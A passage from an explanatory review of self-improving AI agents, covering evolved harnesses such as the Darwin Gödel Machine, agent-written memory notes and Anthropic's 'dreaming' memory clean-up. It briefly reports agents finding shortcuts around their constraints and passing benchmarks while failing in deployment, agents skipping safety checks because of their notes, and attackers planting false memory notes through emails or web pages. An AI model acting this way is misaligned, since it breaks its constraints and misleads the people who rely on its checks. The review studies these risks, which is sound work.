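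The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Yang and colleagues measured most of their gain against a baseline with no skill, on shorter tasks. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the hand-written skill with a three-word skill, SkillOpt and GEPA gained 18 and 19 points on business workflows with GPT-6-Luna, but this only brought them level with the runs that had started from the hand-written skill. An optimiser can evidently work out much of what a competent person would have written. It is less clear that it can add much to a decent skill, at least on long tasks with few test cases. The results do conflict on transfer, since the gains in Zhou and colleagues' tests did not carry over to another model or benchmark, although most of the skills' extra cost did.

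### The Darwin Gödel Machine

An agent can also edit the program that runs it. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents a coding agent that does this. The agent takes its name from Schmidhuber's Gödel machine but relies on benchmark scores instead of proofs.

It starts with one simple agent that has two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and replacing whole files. The system then repeats a cycle 80 times:

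1. Pick a parent from an archive of earlier agents. High scorers are more likely to be picked, and so are agents with few children. Every agent in the archive keeps some chance.
2. Have the parent study the logs of its own test runs and propose one new feature.
3. Have the parent write that feature into a copy of its own code.
4. Test the new agent on ten coding tasks, and on more if it does well.
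5. Add it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code. Otherwise discard it.

A new agent doesn't have to beat its parent to enter the archive, which is a big difference from SkillOpt. Two agents in the best agent's lineage, from the 4th and 56th cycles, scored lower than their parents, so a system that kept only improvements would have abandoned that lineage.

On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs in Python projects, the score rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, which has exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The winning agent for SWE-bench could view part of a file and replace a single passage. It also tried again if its answer was empty or changed only the tests. Programmers had already built agents with features like these. The best open-source one that the benchmark's organisers had verified scored 51.0% on the same SWE-bench tasks,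 and the machine roughly matched it after starting from a very plain harness.

There was no separate held-out set for the main SWE-bench result, and the 50.0% comes from 200 tasks that also helped to pick the winner. Polyglot shows how much this can matter. The best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks used during the search and 30.7% on the full benchmark. The transfer tests are better evidence:

| Where the agent evolved | Where it was tested | Starting agent | Evolved agent |
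|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-bench, with o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench | Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |

The agent that evolved on SWE-bench did almost as well on Polyglot as the agent that evolved there, but little of the Polyglot agent's gain carried over to SWE-bench. Polyglot exercises mostly involve writing one file from scratch, so an agent evolving on them has less need for good tools for navigating a large project.

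One SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost around $22,000, mostly because every new agent has to attempt dozens of tasks. A later paper, *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026), reports that a full run with newer models costs about $13,000 on SWE-bench and $1,500 on Polyglot.

The weights of the underlying models never changed, and people chose the benchmarks. The agent could not edit the rules for picking parents and keeping the archive, or the hand-written procedure that turned test logs into the next proposal. Within those limits, there is some evidence of literal recursive self-improvement, in which better agents make better improvements. When Zhang and colleagues had the original agent write every modification, progress tapered off quickly. But that version cost less than half as much to run, so the budgets were not equal.

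Sakana AI, a Tokyo company that helped build the system, says that agents in its wider self-improvement research have found shortcuts around their constraints, and that some of their self-modifications passed benchmarks but failed in deployment.

### Successors in 2026

*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the archive but changes the evidence behind each edit. The Darwin Gödel Machine typically works from one failed task at a time, which makes it hard to distinguish a real flaw in the agent from an accident of the task. Suppose a task depends on six parts of the harness and one is faulty. After a single failure, a random guess at the faulty part is right one time in six. If a second failed task shares only two of those parts, and the same fault caused both failures, the fault must be in one of those two, and a random guess is right half the time. The new system therefore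 shows the agent two of its own traces together, or its own trace next to another agent's trace of the same task, where the other agent comes from a different line of descent.

Evolving the harness raised the Polyglot score of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small open-weight model, from 50.8% to 93.3% without changing the model's weights. Liu and colleagues then ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro in the evolved harness and got 96.9%. The harness clearly works with another model, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro is also much larger, so the 96.9% alone isn't enough to determine how much the harness contributed. The Darwin Gödel Machine's increase from 19.0% to 59.5% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet is clearer evidence of transfer because it compares two harnesses on the same model.

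Scores from this family of systems are hard to rank. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists 53% for the Self-Improving Coding Agent, an early related system, on a random part of SWE-bench Verified, and 56.7% and 78.3% for two later systems on a 60-task subset. The systems used different models, and on 60 tasks one extra success adds 1.7 points.

A more basic limitation is that the Darwin Gödel Machine relies on its task resembling its method of improvement. Getting better at coding may help an agent rewrite its own code, but getting better at poetry probably won't. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) address this by combining the part that does the task and the part that makes the changes into one program, all of which the agent can edit. In their experiments, the part that makes the changes gave itself a persistent memory and a way to track performance across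 versions. They evolved agents on reviewing scientific papers and designing rewards for robots, then moved them to grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. The transferred agents were still good at producing better graders, and nearly all of the benefit came from the part that makes the changes.

That is an improvement in the ability to improve, and it carried over to a new subject. But as the paper states, the results do not establish self-accelerating improvement. The models, tasks and graders stayed fixed, as did the rule for picking parents in the main experiments. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) also evolves the graders along with the agents. One of its runs produces a paper writer, a reviewer and an adversarial reviewer together. A rising score in such a system could mean a better writer or a more lenient reviewer, so separate held-out tests become even more important.

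### What has reached products

Revising tool descriptions is now an ordinary product feature. The Microsoft and AWS services described earlier both propose such changes, and Microsoft's also edits skill files. SkillOpt's released plugin updates an agent's skill file based on the agent's scored tasks. The plugin's safety depends on the grader. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) connected the plugin to a grader that rewarded completing harmful tasks, so an edit could pass the validation check because it made the agent better at those tasks.

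Agents that freely rewrite their own source code are still used only in research. Zhang, Hu and colleagues kept theirs in isolated environments with time limits and did not use the evolved agents for real development work. Kargwal, writing for Arize, which sells software for monitoring agents, calls the Darwin Gödel Machine and *Hyperagents* research systems and "not deployment patterns". Kargwal advises companies to keep the version history, the grader and the final human approval outside anything the agent can edit.

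Self-editing code is more modest in commercial products. A coding agent edits the harness, and an engineer reviews the change as they would a colleague's code. OpenAI's May 2026 guide describes this process, and Arize sells agents that work this way. The edit itself may still be much like one from the Darwin Gödel Machine.

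## How do notes that an agent writes for itself change its later work?

An agent can also improve during ordinary work by saving notes for its later sessions. Suppose the travel agent approves a Lisbon hotel that exceeds the price cap once the hotel adds city tax. When the session ends, the harness gives the trace to a model, usually the same one that did the task, and prompts it to write a lesson. The model writes "add city tax before comparing a price with the cap", and the harness saves it. When an employee requests a trip to Porto the following week, the harness searches the saved notes, finds this one and puts it in the context with the request.

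The weights stay the same, so if someone deletes the note, the old mistake can come back.

The simplest harness puts every saved note into every context. Once there are too many notes for that, the harness has to search for relevant ones. A common method uses an embedding model, which turns each piece of text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The harness then picks the notes whose lists are closest to that of the new task.

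### Facts, records and rules

People use "memory" for several kinds of note. A stored fact about a user, such as "Maria wants an aisle seat", makes the service more personal but doesn't make the agent better at approving trips. A record of a past run shows what the agent did, either as a full trace or as a shortened list of steps. A general rule, like the line about city tax, gives advice without the details of a particular run.

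Research on self-improvement mostly concerns records and rules. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares a well-known system of each type. Agent Workflow Memory turns successful runs into step-by-step workflows and shows the agent all of them. ReasoningBank writes more general insights from both successes and failures, and retrieves only the most relevant ones.

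Detailed steps in an agent's notes are easy to follow even when they are wrong for the task. *STRATA* (2026) describes a case from ScienceWorld, a text simulation of science experiments. The agent retrieved a procedure for a task that looked similar but had the opposite goal, and carried it out exactly. It scored −100 with one model and −80 with another, while an agent without memory solved the task. According to *STRATA*, general rules are safer but less helpful.

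### Reflexion

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) popularized having a model write down its own lessons. It divided the work among an actor that attempts the task, an evaluator that judges the attempt, and a self-reflection model that writes what went wrong. On AlfWorld's household tasks, the evaluator could be very crude. It triggered a reflection if the agent kept repeating an action with the same result or took more than 30 actions. The environment then reset, and the agent retried the task with its last three reflections in the context.

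The Reflexion agent, which wrote reflections on its failed attempts, completed 130 of 134 tasks over 12 rounds of retries. An agent that retried without writing reflections stopped improving after six or seven rounds. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, Reflexion scored 91%, compared with the previous best of 80% by GPT-4. The reflections themselves seem to help, since on HotpotQA questions the model scored 8 points higher with a reflection added than when it was only shown its last attempt.

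However, Reflexion retries a single task, and Lindenbauer, Groh and Schütze (2025) point out in *From Knowledge to Noise* that it discards its reflections when that task is over. A travel agent rarely approves the same trip twelve times, so it would need lessons that help with other trips.

### How ACE keeps a playbook

A later system, Dynamic Cheatsheet, carried its lessons from task to task in one document, which the model rewrote in full after each task. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025; not the Darwin Gödel Machine team) reports a test of it on AppWorld, where agents write code to operate simulated apps such as email and payments. At step 60 the document was 18,282 tokens long and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step the model rewrote the document as 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent scored with no notes.

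Models tend to shorten a long document when they rewrite it, so a single bad rewrite can erase everything the agent has collected. Zhang and colleagues call this context collapse.

Their own system, Agentic Context Engineering (ACE), never rewrites the whole document. It keeps a "playbook" of separate bullet points, each with an identifier and counters for how often it has helped or harmed. An update works like this:

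1. A generator attempts a task with the playbook in its context, and marks the bullets that were useful or misleading.
2. A reflector reads the trace and any feedback, and works out what lessons follow. It may go over them several times.
3. A curator condenses the lessons into a small set of new or corrected bullets.
4. Ordinary code, with no model involved, merges these into the playbook and updates the counters. The other bullets stay exactly as they were.
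5. The code compares bullets by meaning and removes near-duplicates, either after every update or only when the playbook gets too long.

The generator, reflector and curator were all the same model, DeepSeek-V3.1, so no stronger model was supplying the insights. ACE can learn from a set of training tasks before the test, from the test tasks as they arrive, or both. When it learns during the test, it attempts each task before it updates the playbook with that task's lessons. These are the AppWorld results:

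| Method | When it learns | Correct answers supplied? | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | – | – | 42.4 |
| GEPA | Before the test | Yes | 46.4 |
| ACE | Before the test | Yes | 59.4 |
| ACE | Before the test | No | 57.2 |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet | During the test | No | 51.9 |
| ACE | During the test | No | 56.1 |
| ACE | Before and during the test | No | 59.5 |

The average combines results from a normal and a harder set of tasks. For each set, it counts both single tasks and groups of related tasks, and the agent gets credit for a group only if it completes every task in it.

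ACE did almost as well without the correct answers because AppWorld shows the agent whether its code ran or failed. Most of the gain came from making small updates to the playbook. On the normal tasks, ACE raised the average from 53.3 to 70.3, but a version that rewrote the playbook each time reached only 56.9. ACE also helped newer models, though by less. GPT-5.1 went from 54.2 to 65.8 on the normal tasks when it learned during the test.

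### Tasks that come only once

Before the test, ACE can go over its training tasks up to five times. *The Limits of Prompt-Based Self-Improvement in Language Model Agents*, a Carnegie Mellon master's thesis (Hu, 2026), studies agents that attempt each task only once. This is closer to a job in which actions have lasting consequences and the agent may not get a second try.

Hu first tested whether the optimiser, which updates the playbook, could get better at doing so. Two variants gave it a memory that lasted from task to task, and one of them began with experience from offline retries. On AppWorld, neither reliably beat the ACE-style system it was based on. In a test with a smaller model, the optimiser with a memory produced a much larger playbook and the agent did worse. *Hyperagents* had found that the part making the improvements could itself improve, and that this improvement carried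 over to a new subject. The two set-ups are very different, but Hu's result suggests that giving the optimiser a memory is not enough to produce such gains.

AppWorld suits notes well because its tasks are related and reuse the same interfaces. Hu therefore tried ACE on Toolathlon, a harder and more varied benchmark of tool use, and found no consistent gain over agents that did not adapt. The experiment could not show why. The tasks may have had too little in common, or the failures may have offered few useful lessons.

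Hu built an automated audit that checked traces against the benchmark's internal files, and ran it on 74 tasks that agents often failed. All 74 reports included problems with the benchmark, but only 35 also included an agent fault supported by the evidence. An agent that wrote a lesson after failing one of the other 39 tasks might have been correcting a mistake it hadn't made.

Hu picked tasks that agents kept failing, and defective tasks are especially likely to be among them. The audit therefore can't be used to estimate how common these problems are in Toolathlon overall.

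### How a failed score teaches the wrong lesson

A model that sees only a score has to guess why a run failed. Ye and colleagues read the notes that ReasoningBank wrote on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on simulated websites, and found some odd guesses. In one task, a shopper with jaw bruxism (teeth grinding) asked for something to relieve it. The expected answer was a product from the shop, such as a mouth guard. The agent recommended seeing a dentist, failed, and wrote a note about gathering patient details before giving medical guidance. Other notes recommended using APIs, although the agent had only a web browser. The model writing the notes had no information about that limit. In some cases, a bug in the grader marked a successful run as a failure, and the agent invented a lesson to explain it.

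A successful run can be just as misleading. When a map website was slow to load, the agent sometimes used the haversine formula to estimate the straight-line distance over the Earth's surface instead of finding the distance by road. The estimate was occasionally close enough to pass, so the agent saved the method as a good strategy and retrieved it in later runs. The method spread more when it entered the notes earlier.

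These errors can leave an agent worse off than it would be without notes. On WebArena, ReasoningBank raised the success rate by 1.5 points with the tasks in their usual order, a gain that could easily be chance, but lowered it by 4.5 points with the tasks shuffled. The usual order starts with easy tasks, so most of the early notes come from runs that succeeded. A real company's requests don't arrive sorted by difficulty. Ye and colleagues then gave the note-writing model the grading criteria, the browser's error messages and clearer instructions. This recovered 31% of the loss, but with shuffled tasks the agent still did worse than without notes.

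Even with a perfect grader, an agent can draw a bad lesson from an unlucky failure. If a tool has worked 270 times out of 300, one more failure lowers its success rate from 90.0% to 89.7%, which is no reason to switch to a tool that works 60% of the time. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested whether models would switch anyway. The study used 256 invented tasks, each with two tools and a log of at least 180 runs per tool. In a scripted run, the better tool failed by chance, and a model wrote a lesson about the failure using ReasoningBank's instructions. A fresh session of the same model then saw the log, the failure and the lesson, and chose a tool for the next run.

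With the lesson in its notes, the agent chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time. With an irrelevant note instead, this fell to 0.4%, so the failure alone did not mislead it. The effect varied widely among the 11 models. Six of them, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and Kimi K3, showed a clear effect, while for the Claude and GPT models any effect was under 10 percentage points. The effect was also about four times as large when the log left out the fact that failures were independent of one another. Switching is more defensible in that case, since a recent failure could mean that the tool is currently broken.

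ReasoningBank uses separate instructions for successes and failures. Nakayashiki tried a single instruction for both, which also let the model write that nothing needed to change, and the rate fell to 3.1%. This simple fix makes sense because a model that has to produce a lesson after every failure will produce one even when there is nothing to learn.

### Notes that hurt a coding agent

Accurate notes can also do harm simply by being in the context. Lindenbauer and colleagues expected notes to help a coding agent, since it could remember how a project was organised and skip some of the exploring. They built CTIM-Rover, a version of the bug-fixing agent AutoCodeRover with notes drawn from 236 successful runs. Some notes were about programming in general and others about particular projects. The agent could also see the record of a similar past run when there was one.

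On 45 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the original agent solved 42%. The full CTIM-Rover solved 40%, and a version with only the notes solved 31%, five tasks fewer than the original. Even on Django, the project with by far the most training runs, the notes-only version did worse.

Lindenbauer and colleagues examined two of the failures closely. In one, the original agent went straight to the function that contained the bug, "to_python". The agent with notes was distracted by another function, "clean", a word that also appeared in one of its notes, in advice about redirecting web addresses. When the researchers deleted that note, the agent fixed the bug.

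In the other case, the bug report named a constant, FIXTURE_DIRS. The original agent searched for it, but the agent with notes did not. None of its notes mentioned a constant, and the researchers suspected that the lower-case names in them made the agent less likely to search for names in capitals. They added a note that read "GRANDMA LIKES PASTA", and the agent solved the task.

Each of these is a single rerun, and 45 tasks is a small test, so some of the result may be luck. The agent also ran on GPT-4o, an old model, although Ye and colleagues saw their losses with the newer GPT-5 mini. CTIM-Rover's main weakness was probably putting all its notes into the context at the start of every task, relevant or not. Lindenbauer and colleagues recommend retrieving only those relevant to the task.

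Notes can help coding agents. In *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026), notes from one kind of coding work generally improved performance on other kinds, and a larger collection of notes helped more. The failures came from applying a note where it did not belong, such as using a routine for writing files in the language R in a C++ project.

### When notes help

Notes are worth keeping when tasks recur, the feedback is reliable, and something removes the bad or redundant ones.

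A note helps with a new task only if that task resembles the old one in the respect the lesson depends on, which is not always obvious. *Marginal Advantage Accumulation for Memory-Driven Agent Self-Evolution* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent whose charts keep failing review because the axes have no labels. The note "Always add axis labels" fixes ordinary charts but causes errors in heatmaps and 3D plots. The paper's method waits for evidence from several batches of tasks. A model estimates how well the agent would do on each batch with and without the note, and the system keeps a running average of the difference. A note that helps with line charts and harms heatmaps ends up with an average near zero.

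Notes that are too broad can be dangerous as well as unhelpful. In *The Memory Trap* (2026), agents wrote notes during routine clean-up chores and then faced tasks with much higher stakes. They took an unsafe action less than 1% of the time without notes, but with notes Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 66% to 81% of cases and Opus 4.7 in 35% to 58%. For example, after a user asked an agent to stop requesting confirmation, its note also led it to skip safety checks it could have run by itself.

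For notes to keep helping, the agent's tools also have to stay the same. *Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) found that past experience raised success from 63% to 100% when the documentation was incomplete, but success fell to 23% if the tool had since changed without notice.

ACE's notes can lower scores when it lacks reliable feedback. FiNER, a benchmark of labelling figures in financial documents, gives no sign of whether an answer is right, unlike AppWorld. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 70.7% on FiNER without notes. With ACE learning during the test, it scored 76.7% if it received the correct answers and 67.3% if it did not. Occasional bad lessons are less of a problem. When Zhang and colleagues made the reflector give harmful advice at every fifth step, ACE still scored 76.1%, compared with 78.3% with no deliberately harmful advice. It fell below the starting score only when every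 update was harmful.

Pruning matters partly because longer notes cost more to process. ACE's playbook more than doubled the text the model read for each AppWorld task, although providers charge less for text they have recently processed, and that discount applies to most of a playbook. On FiNER, a playbook capped at 10,000 tokens worked as well as one capped at 100,000, so much of the longer playbook was evidently unnecessary.

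Choosing which notes to leave out for a particular task is harder. *Retrieval over ACE Playbooks* (Bethina, Hong and Zhang, 2026) reports that a playbook can reach 174,000 tokens. On FiNER, retrieving about 2,500 tokens' worth of bullets kept roughly 60% of the gain. On AppWorld, a model selected the 50 bullets that seemed most relevant to each task. This helped on the hardest tasks when the playbook was messy, but with a well-refined playbook it cut success on those tasks from 52.4% to 33.3%. Hard tasks depend on notes about rare exceptions, which are difficult to recognise as relevant from the task description alone.

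A stricter approach is to test each note before saving it, as the systems in the previous section do with code and skill files. *When Should Agents Remember?* (Tang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) treats a lesson as a hypothesis with a stated condition for applying it. The system adds the lesson temporarily and runs the agent on three kinds of task: ones the lesson should help with, lookalikes where it might wrongly be applied, and ones the agent already solves. It saves the lesson only if the average gain on the first kind is large enough and the failures and losses on the other two are small enough. If a lesson helps but is too broad, the system narrows the condition once and tests again. By the paper's measure, 3.6% of the saved lessons were harmful. The method needs tasks whose outcomes a program can check, and it takes extra runs to test every note, including those it discards.

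## How are an agent's notes corrected and reorganised between sessions?

A note that passed a test when the agent saved it can become wrong. Suppose the travel agent correctly records that the hotel cap for Lisbon is $180 a night. In June the company raises the cap to $210, and the agent saves the new figure as a second note during a session that month. The store now holds both notes, and the harness may retrieve either one for the next trip.

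Agents make small additions to their notes as they work, and over many sessions the notes fill up with duplicates, contradictions and outdated entries, according to *Dreams*, Anthropic's documentation for a feature that cleans up memory notes. An agent with such notes can do worse than one with none. Bronsdon (2026), in *The State of Agent Memory*, cites a test in which an agent that only ever added notes scored 0.21 after the facts changed, while an agent with no memory scored 0.31.

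Stronger models are better at correcting their notes as they work. Letta, a company that sells software for agents with memory, tested models on a memory store in which one rule was spread across three places. Strong models such as Claude Opus 5 removed the outdated text, while weaker ones made minimal edits that left contradictions. Models still struggle to keep up with information that changes over months. In tests by Genies, another company, even the best systems scored only in the low 20s out of 100 when they had to remember information over three months.

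Some notes are wrong when the agent saves them, and in later sessions they look just like accurate notes. Even if each session has only a 1% chance of saving a false note, and nothing removes false notes, the chance that the store contains at least one after 100 sessions is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

### What happens in a dream

Anthropic calls its clean-up process "dreaming". It launched the feature on 6 May 2026 (SiliconANGLE, 2026) for Claude Managed Agents, a service in which Anthropic runs the harness for developers. Dreaming is still a research preview. It changes stored text but not the model's weights.

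A dream works like this:

1. The developer's code chooses a memory store, between 1 and 100 past sessions, and a Claude model to do the work. It can also give instructions, such as to concentrate on preferences about coding style.
2. The service copies the store. All later changes go into the copy.
3. The model reads the notes alongside the full transcripts of the chosen sessions. It merges duplicates, replaces outdated or contradicted entries with the latest value, and adds new lessons from the transcripts.
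4. The developer inspects the new store and either attaches it to future sessions or deletes it.

The job takes a few minutes to a few hours. Anthropic charges the model's normal price per token, so the cost is roughly proportional to the number and length of the sessions.

In the Lisbon example, a dream would probably keep $210 and drop $180. Preferring the latest value makes sense if the cap changed, but not if the agent misread the policy in the June session. The model can use the transcripts to check where the $210 came from.

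A dream can also compare sessions, so it can pick up a mistake that several agents have made, even if each made it only once. Many chatbots shorten long conversations by summarising the older parts, a process called compaction, but SiliconANGLE points out that this covers only one conversation with one agent.

Developers can review the changes first or let dreaming update the memory automatically, according to Anthropic's launch announcement, *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026). GEPA and SkillOpt keep an edit only if it raises the score on some set of tasks, but the documented dreaming process doesn't score the new memory store. Because the old store is still there, a developer could easily run the same tasks with both and compare the results.

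The launch announcement says that Harvey, which makes AI software for lawyers, used dreaming to help its agents remember details such as workarounds for particular file types, and that completion rates rose about sixfold in its tests. Harvey hasn't published the design of these tests, so it is unclear how many tasks they covered or whether the comparison was with ordinary notes or no notes. A completion rate can't exceed 100%, so a sixfold rise means the agents were finishing at most about 17% of the tasks before. They may have been failing repeatedly for a few fixable reasons, which is where notes help most. An agent that already finishes 60% of its tasks can't improve by nearly as large a factor.

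Other developers also process notes between sessions. *The bitter lesson for agent memory* (Kumar, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, summarises past sessions into text files once the sessions are idle. Like Claude, Codex makes small updates during a task and leaves deeper clean-up for later, so users don't have to wait for it.

### The wrong side of the mountain

Anthropic presents its main evidence for dreaming in *The components of agent memory* (6 November 2026). One example comes from the video game Pokémon Red, and Qubit's Hungarian news article *Az Anthropic álmodni tanítja az AI-modelljeit, hogy kijavítsák a saját emlékeiket* (2026) recounts it in detail.

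The player has to cross Mt. Moon, a cave system with its entrance in the west and its exit in the east. A building where players heal their Pokémon stands beside the entrance. Claude used this building as a landmark but wrongly noted that it was on the eastern side, so whenever Claude left it, Claude thought it had already crossed the cave. A one-way ledge near the entrance also drops the player back onto the path they came from. Claude fell off it three times, then walked back to the previous town. That run never reached Cerulean City, on the far side of the cave.

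The researchers then ran a dream on the same folder of notes. The model compared the notes with the word-for-word log of the session and corrected the mistake. With the corrected note, Claude went straight back into the cave and reached Cerulean City in just under 2,000 steps.

This is a single example, which Anthropic presumably picked because it worked well. But it shows why the log is necessary. The false note did not contradict any other note, so a model that only tidied the notes would have had no reason to change it.

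### What is worth writing down

Anthropic also compared how two models took notes during about 10,000 steps of the same game. Claude Sonnet 3.7, from early 2025, recorded almost everything, often with a new file for each battle, item or character. It ended up with 413 files in 225 folders, nearly a million characters in all, and one of the badges that mark progress. Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, wrote about 43,000 characters in ten files and won four badges. (Another account, 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构*, gives nine files.)

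Sonnet 3.7's notes went out of date quickly because the game state kept changing, and the model spent more and more time organising them. At one point it did nothing but create and delete files for 17 steps. Fable 5 wrote down strategies it had tried and rules it had worked out, which it would otherwise have lost, and left out whatever it could read off the screen, such as its money or position.

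The badge counts are weak evidence that short notes are better. Thomas points out in *Claude tournait en rond dans Pokémon* that Anthropic describes one game per model. Fable 5 is also a much more capable model and would probably have won more badges whatever it wrote down.

A test on CL-Bench, a benchmark of learning from experience, is more informative because it runs the same model with and without notes. The agent answers a series of questions by querying a database. After each answer it receives the correct solution and can save notes. Every question starts a new session, so only the saved files carry over. Park (2026), in *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기*, gives these average scores:

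| Model | With notes | Without notes | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | about 0.82 | 0.564 | about 0.26 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 0.833 | 0.644 | 0.189 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.838 | 0.655 | 0.183 |

With notes, Opus 5 did better than either newer model did without them, and nearly as well as both did with them. However, the results for ACE suggested that notes work best under conditions like these, where the questions are all about the same database and the feedback is always correct. The CL-Bench scores measure the benefit of keeping notes at all, which is separate from the benefit of dreaming.

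杨 reports that the older Sonnet 4.6 saved guesses it never tested, and that Opus 5 was the first model to complete the whole cycle of failing, working out why, checking the explanation and saving it as a rule. A later session can rely on a tested rule, but it may mistake an untested guess for one.

Telling the models what to save did not help. When the researchers required notes only on failures, the benefit shrank. According to Qubit, the more advanced models did better when the researchers told them only that they could take notes for later tasks. Developers who wrote detailed note-taking instructions for an older model may therefore want to test whether a newer one does better without them.

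### Turning 350,000 documents into a wiki

A dream can also create new material from existing documents. Anthropic tried this on about 350,000 internal documents from Stainless, a software company it bought in May 2026. The documents totalled about 420 million tokens, far more than a model can read at once. Over 128 successive sessions, agents running on Opus 5 wrote, corrected and extended a wiki of linked pages.

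Anthropic tested the result on 25 questions. An agent that could read only the wiki scored 13% after two sessions of dreaming and 48% after 128, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 研究称 Claude AI 智能体可以靠“做梦”变得更聪明*. IT之家 reports these figures as the share of questions that met the standard, but Qubit describes them as the share of grading criteria that the answers met. Qubit's reading is more plausible, since 13% of 25 questions is 3.25, which is not a whole number.

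Even after 128 sessions, using the wiki alone scored lower than searching the original documents, which scored 53%. Using both scored highest, at 61%, and took about 20,000 fewer tokens per question than search alone. The test had 25 questions, so the eight-point gain amounts to about two questions, and a different set could easily have given a larger or smaller gain.

The wiki seems to help most when an answer depends on several documents. Portfolio's *Az emberihez hasonló „álmodással” kísérletezik az Anthropic az AI-ügynökeinél* (2026) reports that in another of Anthropic's tests, on documents about company mergers and acquisitions, Claude answered 87% of such questions correctly with its wiki and 73% by searching the documents directly. Park mentions a task that mostly needed one document at a time, where the wiki made no clear difference. This makes sense because the wiki already connects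 the documents, and a question about one document doesn't need those connections.

Whether a wiki saves money depends on how often people use it. If building one meant reading all 420 million tokens once, and each question then used 20,000 fewer tokens, it would take 21,000 questions to make up for the reading alone. A large company might ask that many in a few months, but a small team might never ask that many. The documents also keep changing, and updating the wiki adds to the cost.

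### Finding the right note

A correct note has no effect if the agent never reads it. Lorica (2026), in *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep*, gives an example from Continual-ARC, a benchmark in which puzzles recur. One agent system had stored a rule for every recurring puzzle, but it automatically picked only six notes before seeing each task. The right rule was available on 154 of the repeat visits but was among the six picked on only 40 of them.

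One remedy is to put the most important notes into the context at the start of every session. Dreaming can select these and leave rarer details in files that the agent searches when it needs them. 杨 reports that too much preloaded text makes the model worse at following instructions, so the selection has to stay short. A mistake in these notes is also the most harmful kind, since every later task starts with it. Anthropic's researchers therefore recommend checking notes more often if the agent uses them a lot or they are likely to go out of date.

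Kumar, who writes for the software company Hatchery, argues for much less organising, because any summary leaves something out and its writer can't know what a future task will need. Hatchery's alternative is to keep the complete log of past events and let the agent search it with database queries. Kumar reports that this matched or beat specialised memory systems on all the major memory benchmarks, and that adding dreaming brought no further improvement on strong models.

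The tests differ, so this result may not contradict Anthropic's. Kumar's agents searched a log of their own past events, while Anthropic's wiki covered a whole company's documents. Both companies also have a product to promote. The results still support keeping the original records available, since Anthropic's best score came from adding search to the wiki, and the Pokémon correction would have been impossible without the log. For an agent with a modest history and a strong model, searching the log is probably better to try first, because it needs no background processing.

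### Who can change a note

In Claude Managed Agents, memories are files that developers can export and edit. According to Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, several agents can share a store with different permissions. The travel company could let every agent read but not change the official hotel caps, and give each employee a separate store where the agent can record preferences, such as Maria's for an aisle seat. An audit log records which agent and session each memory came from, and developers can return to an earlier version or remove sensitive text from the history.

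These controls matter most when somebody plants a false note on purpose. An agent that reads emails and web pages may come across text designed to make it save a false claim, such as that a certain hotel is exempt from the price cap. The attacker needs to succeed only once, because the agent will read the note in later sessions even if it never sees the original text again.

Read-only permissions limit how far a planted note can spread. If an agent can write only to Maria's store, a planted note there can't affect other employees. A developer who discovers one bad session can use the audit log to find everything else written in that session. Rolling back the store does not undo trips the agent has already approved, so an important rule, such as the price cap, should also be in ordinary code that blocks any booking that breaks it, whatever the notes contain.

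Dreaming could help or hurt here. A model that checks the hotel claim against the transcript might notice that it came from an email, not the travel policy. But the model also reads the planted text in the transcript, and it might copy the claim into a store that many agents share. This is a good reason for a person to review changes to shared notes, even if changes to one user's preferences go through automatically.

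Reviewing is harder in consumer products, where the user is often the only person who could spot a mistake. ChatGPT's memory was originally a list of saved facts that users could read and delete, but in April 2025 OpenAI extended it to also draw on their past chats. Noticing that an answer is slightly off because of something the system inferred from a conversation months ago is much harder than spotting the wrong home town in a list.

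Correcting notes also requires keeping the records they came from, which may include private conversations. Dreaming is not available under Anthropic's zero-data-retention arrangement, except to customers who host the agents themselves. Transcripts stay on the service until the customer deletes them. Anthropic's *Memory tool* describes a separate feature that lets developers keep the notes on their own systems, but they then have to provide the storage and its safeguards. Deleting transcripts quickly protects users' privacy, but it also removes the evidence a company would need to find out that a note was wrong.

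## How does a model train on its own filtered outputs?

An agent must reread its prompt, skill files and notes for every task, but training can put the same lessons into the weights. Suppose the travel company runs the agent 16 times on each of 2,000 old requests. It keeps the runs that ended in the right decision at the right price and fine-tunes the model on them. The new checkpoint is then more likely to add Lisbon's city tax, even without a note about it.

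A model can learn from text it was already able to write because the grader adds information about which attempts worked. The model picks each token partly at random, so it may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. Training on the successful attempts makes similar ones more likely.

The full loop has six steps:

1. Collect problems whose answers a grader can check.
2. Have the current model attempt each problem several times.
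3. Grade the attempts.
4. Keep the ones that pass and discard the rest.
5. Fine-tune the model to write the kept answers when it sees the problems.
6. Repeat with the new checkpoint until the score on held-out problems stops rising.

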